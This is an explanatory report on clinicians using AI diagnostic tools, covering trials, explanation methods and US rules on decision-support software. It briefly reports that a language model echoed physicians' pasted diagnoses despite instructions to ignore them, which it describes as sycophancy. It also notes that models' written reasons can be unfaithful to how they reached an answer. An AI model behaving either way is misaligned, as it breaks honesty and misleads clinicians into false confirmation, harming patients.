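Both groups scored higher than the 76% that physicians using ordinary GPT-4 scored on the same cases in 2023. GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the structured exchange rather than a better model. But their physicians also had more experience with chatbots, and physicians were not randomised between the two trials. Presentation also seems to matter in radiology, where *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of a model's advice had a large effect on how often physicians were right.

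When physicians went first, they pasted their answers in with the case, and the model sometimes followed them although it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the model went first. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A physician who has named the wrong disease may find it on the model's list and mistake this for independent confirmation.

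Software could avoid this by sending the model only the case and withholding its answer until the physician has committed to her own. Penda's AI Consult sends the model the officer's diagnosis along with the rest of the note. That makes sense for a tool that comments on a plan, but it makes a green tick weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right.

### Does the physician's check still help?

In both trials that used these six cases, the model alone scored at least as high as physicians who had its help. This supports an argument that a physician's check adds little once the model is more accurate than she is:

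1. The model is right more often than the physician.
2. Her check changes the decision only if she overrides the model.
3. An override helps only if the model is wrong and she is right.
4. Physicians can't identify the model's errors well enough for their good overrides to outnumber their bad ones.
5. The check therefore takes time without making decisions more accurate, and may make them less accurate.

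The two studies in *Science* suggest that the model is now more accurate on difficult written cases. The claims about overrides are almost true by definition, but they omit that a physician who disagrees with the model can order another test before choosing between the two answers.

Most of the argument therefore depends on whether physicians can identify the model's errors. If a model is right 90% of the time and a physician catches half of its errors, the joint-accuracy formula implies that she must wrongly override fewer than about one in 18 of its correct answers to improve on it. The physicians in Pakistan who consulted the model reached the right diagnosis despite flawed advice roughly half the time. Physicians who reject good advice as often as some of Penda's officers did would far exceed that limit.

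The accuracy figures come from written cases, which somebody could write only after examining the patient. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without physician oversight, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts. Everett and colleagues add that models have trained on many vignette-like texts, which may give them an advantage they would lose at the bedside. Similarly, the revised plans of the health workers in Kano looked better on paper than they did to the physicians who had examined the patients.

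A physician at the bedside may see that the patient looks much sicker than the note suggests, which gives her a good reason to override the model even if its reasoning is better than hers. This shows that someone must examine the patient, but not that the same person should make the final decision, since she could add "grey and sweating" to the note and run the model again. Her power to override is valuable when she has noticed something that she can't easily put into the note or wouldn't think to include.

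The argument also leaves out how often the physician and the model get the same cases wrong. Suppose that in 100 cases the model is wrong in 10 and the physician, working alone, is wrong in 25. If their errors are unrelated, she will be right in seven or eight of the 10 cases that the model gets wrong. If misleading notes and unusual diseases lead both of them to the wrong answer, she may be right in only two, and eight errors will remain however well she chooses between the two answers. The same physician could therefore correct most of the model's errors or only a few, and average scores don't show which.

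Some of this overlap in errors comes from the way hospitals arrange the work. A physician who reads the model's answer first may adopt its mistake, and a model that receives her answer may repeat her mistake. By keeping the two opinions separate, a hospital can use their disagreements to identify patients who might need another test. If their errors were unrelated, the physician and the model in this example would disagree in about 30 cases. The model would be right in roughly three-quarters of them, so the physician would usually be wrong to insist on her own answer. Replacing her with a second model would be cheaper, but two models may share more of their errors than a model and a physician do.

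A third objection is that an average score ignores the severity of errors. The worst errors may also be too rare to appear in a test of this size. If a system makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 cases, Microsoft's test of 629 cases would more likely than not include none. A check that caught such a mistake could justify many unnecessary tests. Everett and colleagues call for safety assessments that estimate how often AI advice makes physicians' decisions worse and how severe the consequences are.

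But physicians will not necessarily catch an error just because it is severe. A narrow rule, such as requiring a second blood test before anyone with chest pain goes home, may give a hospital more protection than telling physicians to check everything.

The argument is therefore most convincing when the notes are complete, mistakes can be corrected, and the physician has no information that the model lacks. These conditions nearly hold when a specialist answers a referral letter without meeting the patient. The argument is much less convincing in an emergency department, where the physician can see the patient and an error may be fatal within hours.

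Microsoft and Beth Israel plan to test how well MAI-DxO can triage people in the emergency waiting room, Lapid reports. Patients will interact with the system themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, according to EconoTimes. The patients would then be operators as well as decision-subjects, and they might tell the system things that no clinician has heard.

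## Do explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model?

In a study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, showing them why a model gave its answer did little to help them catch its errors (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*). The explanations were meant to help clinicians recognize when to ignore the model, for example if it relied on a patient's bones instead of his lungs to diagnose pneumonia.

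### A pneumonia model that detected age

The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed online summaries of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each summary gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure.

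The clinicians first assessed two cases without a model, with 73.0% accuracy. They then assessed six cases with a model's ratings. The model was reasonably accurate in three of these, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each rating and the other 231 to see only the rating.

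| Model | Explanation | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound | Heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | None | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that chance could explain (range −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Healthcare Dive reported that explanations raised accuracy further when the model was sound, but the 1.5-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures.

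The experiment also does not show that heat maps did harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall to argue that transparency can be counterproductive, but does not mention that accuracy fell further when clinicians had no explanation.

The researchers had tried to make the fault easy to see. They trained one model to predict a patient's age from the X-ray and presented its output as a likelihood of pneumonia. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heat maps, highlighting the collarbones, ribs and spine of a patient who did not have pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. According to The Hospitalist, most of the lost accuracy came from false diagnoses of this kind. Sarah Jabbour told the magazine that her team had expected clinicians to notice the misplaced highlights.

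To use the clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlights were outside the lungs, realise that this made the rating unreliable, and diagnose the patient without it. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased. They may have thought a strange heat map was just a poor picture of a sound calculation. Training might help, and so might replacing the picture with a sentence of text, as the researchers suggested. Radiologists might also have done better, since they know X-rays better than most of these participants.

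### Heat maps

Many image-reading tools produce heat maps, which are coloured overlays on the image. Grad-CAM is the most common method for making them in medical imaging studies, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). An image-reading network processes an X-ray in layers, and one of the last layers divides it into a coarse grid. Many detectors, each sensitive to some visual pattern, give a value for every cell of the grid. Grad-CAM calculates how much the network's pneumonia score would change if each detector's values changed slightly, and uses the result as that detector's weight. It then adds up the weighted values in each cell, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the X-ray in colour.

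A heat map can expose a gross fault, such as a model that relies on bones or on a label at the edge of the film. It is much worse at confirming that a model is sound, because a highlight in the right place doesn't show what the model detected there.

In 2022, researchers compared how well seven heat-map methods and human experts located signs of ten conditions on X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the work, says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". When a map differs from an expert's marking, the method may have marked the wrong place, or it may have correctly shown that the model used the wrong place, and a doctor who sees one strange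 map can't tell which.

### Feature contributions

For a model that uses entries from a patient's record, the explanation is often a list of how much each entry raised or lowered the patient's score. A widely used method called SHAP calculates these amounts using Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP uses them to divide the difference between the patient's score and the average score among the entries.

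Suppose a sepsis model gives the average patient a risk of 10%, and gives a man with a fever, low blood pressure and high lactate a risk of 58%. (Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) To divide the extra 48 points among the three features, the software works out what the model would predict if it had only some of them. It fills in the missing features with values from other patients and averages the results. In this invented example, it gets:

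| Features the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Fever | 14% |
| Low blood pressure | 20% |
| High lactate | 22% |
| Fever and low blood pressure | 26% |
| Fever and high lactate | 28% |
| Low blood pressure and high lactate | 50% |
| All three | 58% |

The effect of lactate depends on what the model already has. Lactate adds 12 points if it comes first, but 30 points if it comes straight after low blood pressure. The Shapley value is a feature's average effect over every possible order:

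| Order | Fever | Low blood pressure | High lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, pressure, lactate | 4 | 12 | 32 |
| Fever, lactate, pressure | 4 | 30 | 14 |
| Pressure, fever, lactate | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| Pressure, lactate, fever | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Lactate, fever, pressure | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| Lactate, pressure, fever | 8 | 28 | 12 |
| **Average** | **6** | **20** | **22** |

The three averages add up to 48. For a model with *n* features, the value for feature *i* is:

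**φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]**

*S* stands in turn for every set of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in it, and *v*(*S*) is the predicted risk when the model has only those features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

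Such a list can show a doctor that an alert adds nothing to what she already knows. If an antibiotic order contributed most to a sepsis score, as it could in the first version of Epic's model, the score would mostly reflect her own suspicion.

The list can also lead her to miscalculate what the model would predict without one of its inputs. If she learns that the laboratory mishandled the lactate sample, she might subtract its 22 points from 58% and get 36%, but the model would predict 26% without the lactate result. Low blood pressure and high lactate raise the predicted risk by 40 points together but by only 10 and 12 points separately. The Shapley values divide this joint effect between the two features without showing that it exists. They also describe the model, not the illness, so a treatment that lowers the man's lactate won't necessarily lower his risk by 22 points.

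### Similar past cases

Some tools show past cases that the model treats as similar to the new one. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and the software finds the stored images with the closest lists. A radiologist can then compare the lump in front of her with three earlier lumps whose biopsy results she knows, which is close to how she already works. If the images have only a surgical clip in common, she has found a fault in the model.

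But three matches are a small selection. If the nearest three cases were all cancers and the next twenty were all harmless, the display would be accurate but badly misleading. A related method, the counterfactual explanation, gives the smallest change that would have altered the output. For example, it might show that a lactate level of 1.8 would not have set off the alert. This shows how close the patient was to the cut-off, although no real patient may be able to undergo that change.

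### Written reasons

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly identifies what produced the output. The reasons a language model gives may be fluent without being faithful. Orgad and colleagues describe a general way to test faithfulness by changing the part of the model that the explanation identifies and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

A doctor could try a cruder version by editing the note. Suppose a model recommends a scan for a woman with abdominal pain and cites her fever and high white-cell count. If the recommendation stays the same when the doctor deletes both findings, but disappears when the doctor changes the patient's ethnicity, then it depended on her ethnicity rather than the cited findings. The doctor would have to run each version several times, because a language model's answers vary even for the same note.

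The reasons a model writes can influence its answer only if it writes them first, because it uses its own earlier text as input. Even then, it may leave out something else that affected the answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, groups written reasons with heat maps and feature contributions as methods that can make a system seem more interpretable than it is.

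An unfaithful reason, meaning one that misstates how the model reached its answer, can still be good medical advice, like the prompt in Nairobi to check a baby's heart. A clinician can check such advice against the patient, but can't do the same for a claim about the model, such as that it gave most weight to the ECG. Written reasons are therefore more useful for checking a diagnosis than for detecting a faulty model.

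### Effects on accuracy

Two reviews from 2026 cover many more experiments than Jabbour's. Both count how many studies found each result rather than pooling effect sizes, so a study of ten clinicians can count as much as one of 400.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers only studies with at least 30 participants. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed imaging studies of any size, and their results were more favourable. Of 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, 23 reported a benefit, four found no effect, one found harm and six had mixed results.

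Part of the difference comes from what the studies compared. The benefits that Ud Din and colleagues list include a rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. But the neurosurgeons reached 87.7% with the model's output alone, and the further gain from adding a heat map was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* similarly reports that clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the model's output, and that explanations produced no significant further gain.

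*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) is more optimistic, finding that explainable tools often outperform both unaided clinicians and opaque models working alone. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, because a clinician given a model's output without an explanation might also outperform both.

The imaging studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. In the only study that tested explanations during live care, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

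Some kinds of explanation may work better than others. In a study by Prinster and colleagues, described in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists were more accurate when explanations marked features of the individual image than when they compared it to a typical example. But Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which showing examples raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Findings also differ on who benefits. Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most, but in a study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, explanations helped only experts when the model was uncertain.

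### Effects on trust

Explanations raise trust more often than they raise accuracy, at least in imaging. Ud Din and colleagues' review includes 33 studies that measured trust or confidence directly, and 24 of them found an increase. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) also found that explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but often took more mental effort to use.

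Greater trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is reliable. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies of clinicians' attitudes. Four reported more trust with explanations, three reported less and three reported no change. Some of the decreases occurred when the model's advice was wrong, and a useful explanation should lower trust in wrong advice. Clinicians may also lose trust because the explanation itself is poor. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which explanations that were confusing or unsuited to the task lowered trust or left it unchanged.

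*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (September 2026) suggests that good explanations may partly make up for the trust a system loses through its errors. That is an advantage for the vendor, but it could be dangerous for a patient whose doctor had rightly begun to doubt the tool.

### Effects on reliance

Few studies measure well whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. Only six of the 51 imaging studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the model was wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that researchers had chosen because they were wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer.

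Both beneficial designs made it harder to accept an answer immediately. One deliberately slowed clinicians down, and the other showed contrasting explanations. An ordinary explanation gives only the case for the model's answer, so it may encourage clinicians to accept that answer whether or not it is correct.

In three studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations made performance worse when the model was wrong, which fits this account. In two studies, including one of those three, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. The joint-accuracy formula shows how the same explanation could have both effects. The clinicians in the earlier example override 10% of a model's right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation halves both rates, their accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5% with a model that is right 90% of the time, but falls from 70%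 to 65% with one that is right only 60% of the time. Whether an experiment showed that explanations help or harm would therefore depend on how accurate its model was.

Jabbour's heat maps do not seem to have been persuasive in this way, since clinicians who saw them did slightly better with both kinds of model. The heat maps may have had little influence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review from June 2026, describes an experiment in which other explanations helped clinicians overall to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also found cases of over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

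### Explanation or proof of accuracy

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should not require explanations for opaque medical models. They object to explanations that software adds to an opaque model afterwards, typically by fitting a second, simpler model to the first one's outputs. The second model can't match the first perfectly, or the first would be unnecessary. Its explanations will therefore sometimes include reasons that had nothing to do with the first model's output, and the doctor won't know when. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They don't object to models that are simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of weights.

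They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that an investigator who relies on one after an accident may be misled. In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued similarly against using after-the-fact explanations to justify trust in a single output.

The point about imperfect copies applies less to Grad-CAM, which uses the network's own internal values, and to Shapley values, which come from the model's own predictions. But both reduce a complicated calculation to one picture or a short list, and the doctor who subtracted 22 points for lactate made that mistake because of what the list left out.

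Babic and colleagues want regulators to rely more on clinical trials, as they do for drugs, at least for riskier devices. On this view, proven accuracy matters more than an explanation. Patients will die, the argument goes, if hospitals choose a simpler model over a more accurate one, a choice some authors have called a "lethal prejudice". Medicine offers good precedents for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed it was wrong.

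Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that the prejudice may lie in favouring accuracy over interpretability. Patients benefit from the decisions clinicians make with a model, and clinicians could make better decisions with a less accurate model that they understand. For example, suppose an opaque model is right 90% of the time, and clinicians override 5% of its right outputs and 10% of its wrong ones. The joint accuracy of clinicians and model is 86.5%. If a readable model is right only 87% of the time, but clinicians override 3% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones, the joint accuracy is 89.6%. The reply depends on clinicians being that much better at catching a readable model's errors. Jabbour's experiment can't settle this, because it added heat maps to opaque models.

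### Readable models and audits

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, goes further than Hatherley and colleagues. According to Orgad and colleagues, she argues that researchers should give up after-the-fact explanations and build models that people can understand from the start.

Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk score than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A doctor who used the score to decide who could safely go home would have discharged people who needed intensive care. With a readable model, she could have seen that asthma lowered the score, and the developers could have corrected the model.

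Defenders of validation reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. They are right, but a test on old records would have missed the danger to patients with asthma, because those in the records did survive more often. A trial might have found it only after some of these patients had been sent home. By contrast, a hospital could have found the age bias in Jabbour's experiment without any explanation, by checking the model's accuracy separately for patients over 80.

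Babic and colleagues accept readable models where they perform about as well as opaque ones, which is more likely when the input is a few entries from a patient's record than when it is a scan. They also prefer readable models, even if they are somewhat less accurate, for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, because patients are entitled to a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance.

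The two sides come closest to agreeing on the use of explanations to audit a model before clinicians rely on it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of entries in the record. Researchers who examined how the model worked found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. The model could have made wrong predictions at any hospital where priests visited more or fewer patients.

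Unlike a doctor with one patient, an auditor can look at hundreds of heat maps, so a method that is often wrong about single images may still reveal a pattern. If most of the highlights fall on bones, she can cover the bones and run the model again. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the features that contributed most to correct outputs with those behind wrong ones, but warns that the two lists may overlap. Babic and colleagues also accept that researchers can use explanations to form hypotheses about a model and then test them.

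A hospital may not be able to do all of this with a tool it has bought. Orgad and colleagues note that most methods for examining a model require direct access to its internal settings, which vendors of proprietary models seldom give. The hospital can still change an input and see how the output responds. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users do this too, so that a doctor who doubts a blood pressure reading could enter a different one and see whether the alert remains.

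## The US test of whether a clinician can review the basis

In the United States, a vendor can sell some decision-support software without FDA review if clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. A separate federal rule requires suppliers of electronic records to disclose how developers built and tested their predictive tools, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

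### The four criteria

The Cures Act narrowed the legal definition of a medical device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside the definition only if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
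2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the vendor does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

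The first two criteria concern the software's input data. For example, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. The third criterion concerns the software's output and who receives it.

The fourth criterion rests on the assumption that a clinician who is shown the basis for a recommendation will examine it and then decide on her own judgement. The vendor controls only the disclosure. Because the criterion concerns how the vendor intends the tool to be used, not how clinicians actually use it, a tool could meet it even if most doctors accepted its suggestions without reviewing the basis.

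Exempt software needs no FDA clearance, so the vendor first judges whether its own tool qualifies. The government can bring a tool back under device regulation if it finds, after public comment, that the tool would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the vendor should disclose

The FDA issued its current guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, and a vendor may satisfy the law in another way. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

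- the intended use, including the intended users and patients
- the inputs the software needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant
- a plain-language account of how developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

Most of these items are transparency in Tomsett and colleagues' terms, and only the last comes close to explaining a particular output. The recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary.

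The FDA also warns against information overload. It advises vendors to put the facts that matter most to the decision first and provide further detail as appropriate. A tool that recommends treatment for kidney failure might show the guideline it applied and a warning that the latest potassium result is missing, with a link to the underlying studies.

Two of the FDA's examples show that whether software counts as a device can depend on what it discloses to the doctor. One tool ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression. Both compare the patient's diagnosis and demographic details with a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it is exempt. The depression tool does neither, so it is a device. Its vendor could apparently make it exempt by disclosing more, without changing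 how it ranks the treatments.

A large training set does not make up for missing details about a tool. In another example, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram from the written findings and the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA still classes it as a device, because doctors can't tell which inputs it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

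### Urgent decisions

The FDA treats automation bias as a reason to limit the exemption. In its guidance, the agency states that the bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information, citing only a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. The FDA concludes that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, so disclosure cannot make it exempt.

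Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked, as a recommendation, but not a single specific output or directive. Applied strictly, this would classify a tool that named the one suitable antibiotic as a device, while a tool that added a poor alternative could avoid regulation. The FDA therefore uses *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The tool is still legally a device, which may matter if a patient sues, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

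Two examples show how urgency limits this discretion. The first tool predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, for a clinician to consider. It uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA would choose not to regulate this tool. It would regulate the second tool, which differs only in predicting events in the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, attributes this to the second tool failing the fourth criterion.

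Both tools could show the doctor the same inputs and model description. With the first, she can repeat a doubtful blood pressure reading next week and then discuss treatment, but with the second she has to decide today whether to admit the patient.

The guidance does not specify where the line falls between these two cases. Enforcement discretion covers a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action. The FDA also classes a tool that predicts admission for heart failure as time-critical, without saying how far ahead it predicts. A vendor whose tool predicts heart attacks within 30 days could not tell from the guidance how the FDA would class the tool.

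The time available for a decision is also a poor measure of the time available for review. A hospital doctor with a 24-hour warning may be able to spend half an hour on the patient's chart, while a family doctor with a ten-minute appointment may have less time to examine a long-term risk score, even though the decision can wait for months.

### Software for patients

Only software for health care professionals can qualify. The FDA defines these professionals broadly, to include nurses, pharmacists and technologists. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers, such as a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes, is a device. Under other policies, the FDA does not enforce the requirements for some lower-risk software, which can include software for patients.

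The rule gives vendors a reason to have clinicians, rather than software, explain recommendations to patients. If a vendor has an exempt tool that lists treatments for arthritis, with reasons, and adds a screen that gives patients the same recommendations, that part of the product would probably become a device. A doctor can read the list aloud to her patient without changing the tool's legal status.

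### Three tools under the test

The criteria would give different results for the sepsis alerts, the mammogram software and the language model that checks clinic notes. The language model, AI Consult, runs in Kenya, so the last column covers a hypothetical similar tool offered by a vendor in the United States.

| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Mammogram reader | Language model that checks notes |
|---|---|---|---|
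| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Depends on its inputs | Not met | Probably met |
| 2. Uses medical information | Depends on its inputs | Not met | Uncertain |
| 3. Recommends options to a clinician | Not met | Not met | Uncertain |
| 4. Clinician can review the basis | Not met | Makes no difference | Uncertain |
| Likely status | Device | Device | Uncertain |

The sepsis alert is clearly a device, because the FDA classes software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis from a patient's record and alerts a clinician as one. If the software also analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, it fails the first two criteria as well. The factors that Bayesian Health's device displays with each flag may help a doctor, but they could not have exempted it. The chest-pain tool that labelled a patient "low risk" would probably be a device too, because the FDA lists software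 that uses ECG reports and heart enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks.

The software that reads mammograms is a device because it analyses an image, even though a radiologist can check its marks more easily than a doctor can check most exempt software. A radiologist's written findings, however, count as medical information, so software can be exempt if it combines earlier mammogram results with family history and genetic status and suggests that a doctor consider more frequent screening.

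The language model is much harder to classify, and the guidance includes no example of one. The model probably meets the first criterion, because the notes it reads are text and a pulse or blood pressure taken once during a visit does not count as a pattern. It is less certain to meet the second, because the FDA expects a tool to rely on information from well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A vendor can put guidelines in the prompt, as Penda did, but the model may also draw on anything in its training text.

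Its comments would sometimes fail the third criterion, because a warning often proposes only one action, but enforcement discretion might then apply. The closest example is software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, and gives only one if the alternatives are highly improbable. That discretion still depends on the fourth criterion, under which the vendor is expected to describe the data behind the model and the studies that validated it. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not know what data the model was trained on.

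Urgency is an even greater obstacle. AI Consult commented on a baby with a stuffy nose and also recommended oxygen for an infant who later died. The FDA can treat separate functions of one product differently, but here one function handles both routine and urgent cases. A US vendor could try to stay exempt by suppressing comments on emergencies, but that would withhold the warnings most likely to save a life. A version that still showed red alerts in emergencies would probably be a device. Whether a version limited to routine care was exempt would depend on what its vendor could disclose.

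### The disclosure rule for electronic records

Many hospitals get predictive tools, such as Epic's sepsis model, from the company that supplies their records system. A second federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs a certification programme for these records systems. Certification is voluntary, but over 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products in early 2024, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

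ONC's rule HTI-1 added requirements for predictive tools to the programme. Since January 2025, certified software that offers such a tool has had to give users 31 *source attributes*, or facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They include who built and funded it, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

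HTI-1 covers some software that the FDA does not review. Its definition includes any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or evaluation. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC health IT certification program* (2023) notes that the definition does not depend on the tool's risk or intended use. A sepsis score and a language model that checks notes would both meet the definition.

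The HTI-1 rule depends on who supplies the tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that a records company must provide the source attributes for any predictive tool it supplies as part of a certified product, even if another company developed the tool. A hospital that bought a mammogram reader separately would probably get no source attributes under the rule.

ONC hoped clinicians would use the information. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised them to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

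### Why the government removed the requirement

ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes both the source attributes and the risk-management requirement for predictive tools. ONC released the final version on 26 October 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, gives 28 December 2026 as the main effective date. The rule also makes many changes unrelated to AI. In all, it cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises another seven, as Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

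According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC also argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that lighter certification will give developers more time to work on what hospitals and doctors need, and that lower barriers to entry will give hospitals and doctors more products to choose from.

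The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). But the estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show what removing the source attributes alone would save. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, welcomed several of the changes without mentioning source attributes.

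Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the disclosures. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose tools and oversee their safety, rather than bedside clinicians. A hospital committee could use the disclosed attributes to question a vendor before buying a tool, and later to compare the tool's results with the vendor's promises.

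These commenters make the stronger argument about who would read the disclosures. If clinicians ignore a disclosure during care, ONC has a reason to stop requiring it on their screens, but it could still have required vendors to give hospitals the same information. ONC's reliance on the FDA is also a weak argument for exempt tools, because the FDA does not review them before sale.

Nonalgorithmic goes too far, however, in concluding that only the discrimination rule now protects patients from tools outside device review. A tool is exempt from that review only if it meets the Cures Act criteria, and the FDA still recommends that vendors of exempt tools disclose the intended use, inputs, training data and validation results. HTI-5 removes the requirements to name a tool's funders, describe plans for monitoring it and manage its risks.

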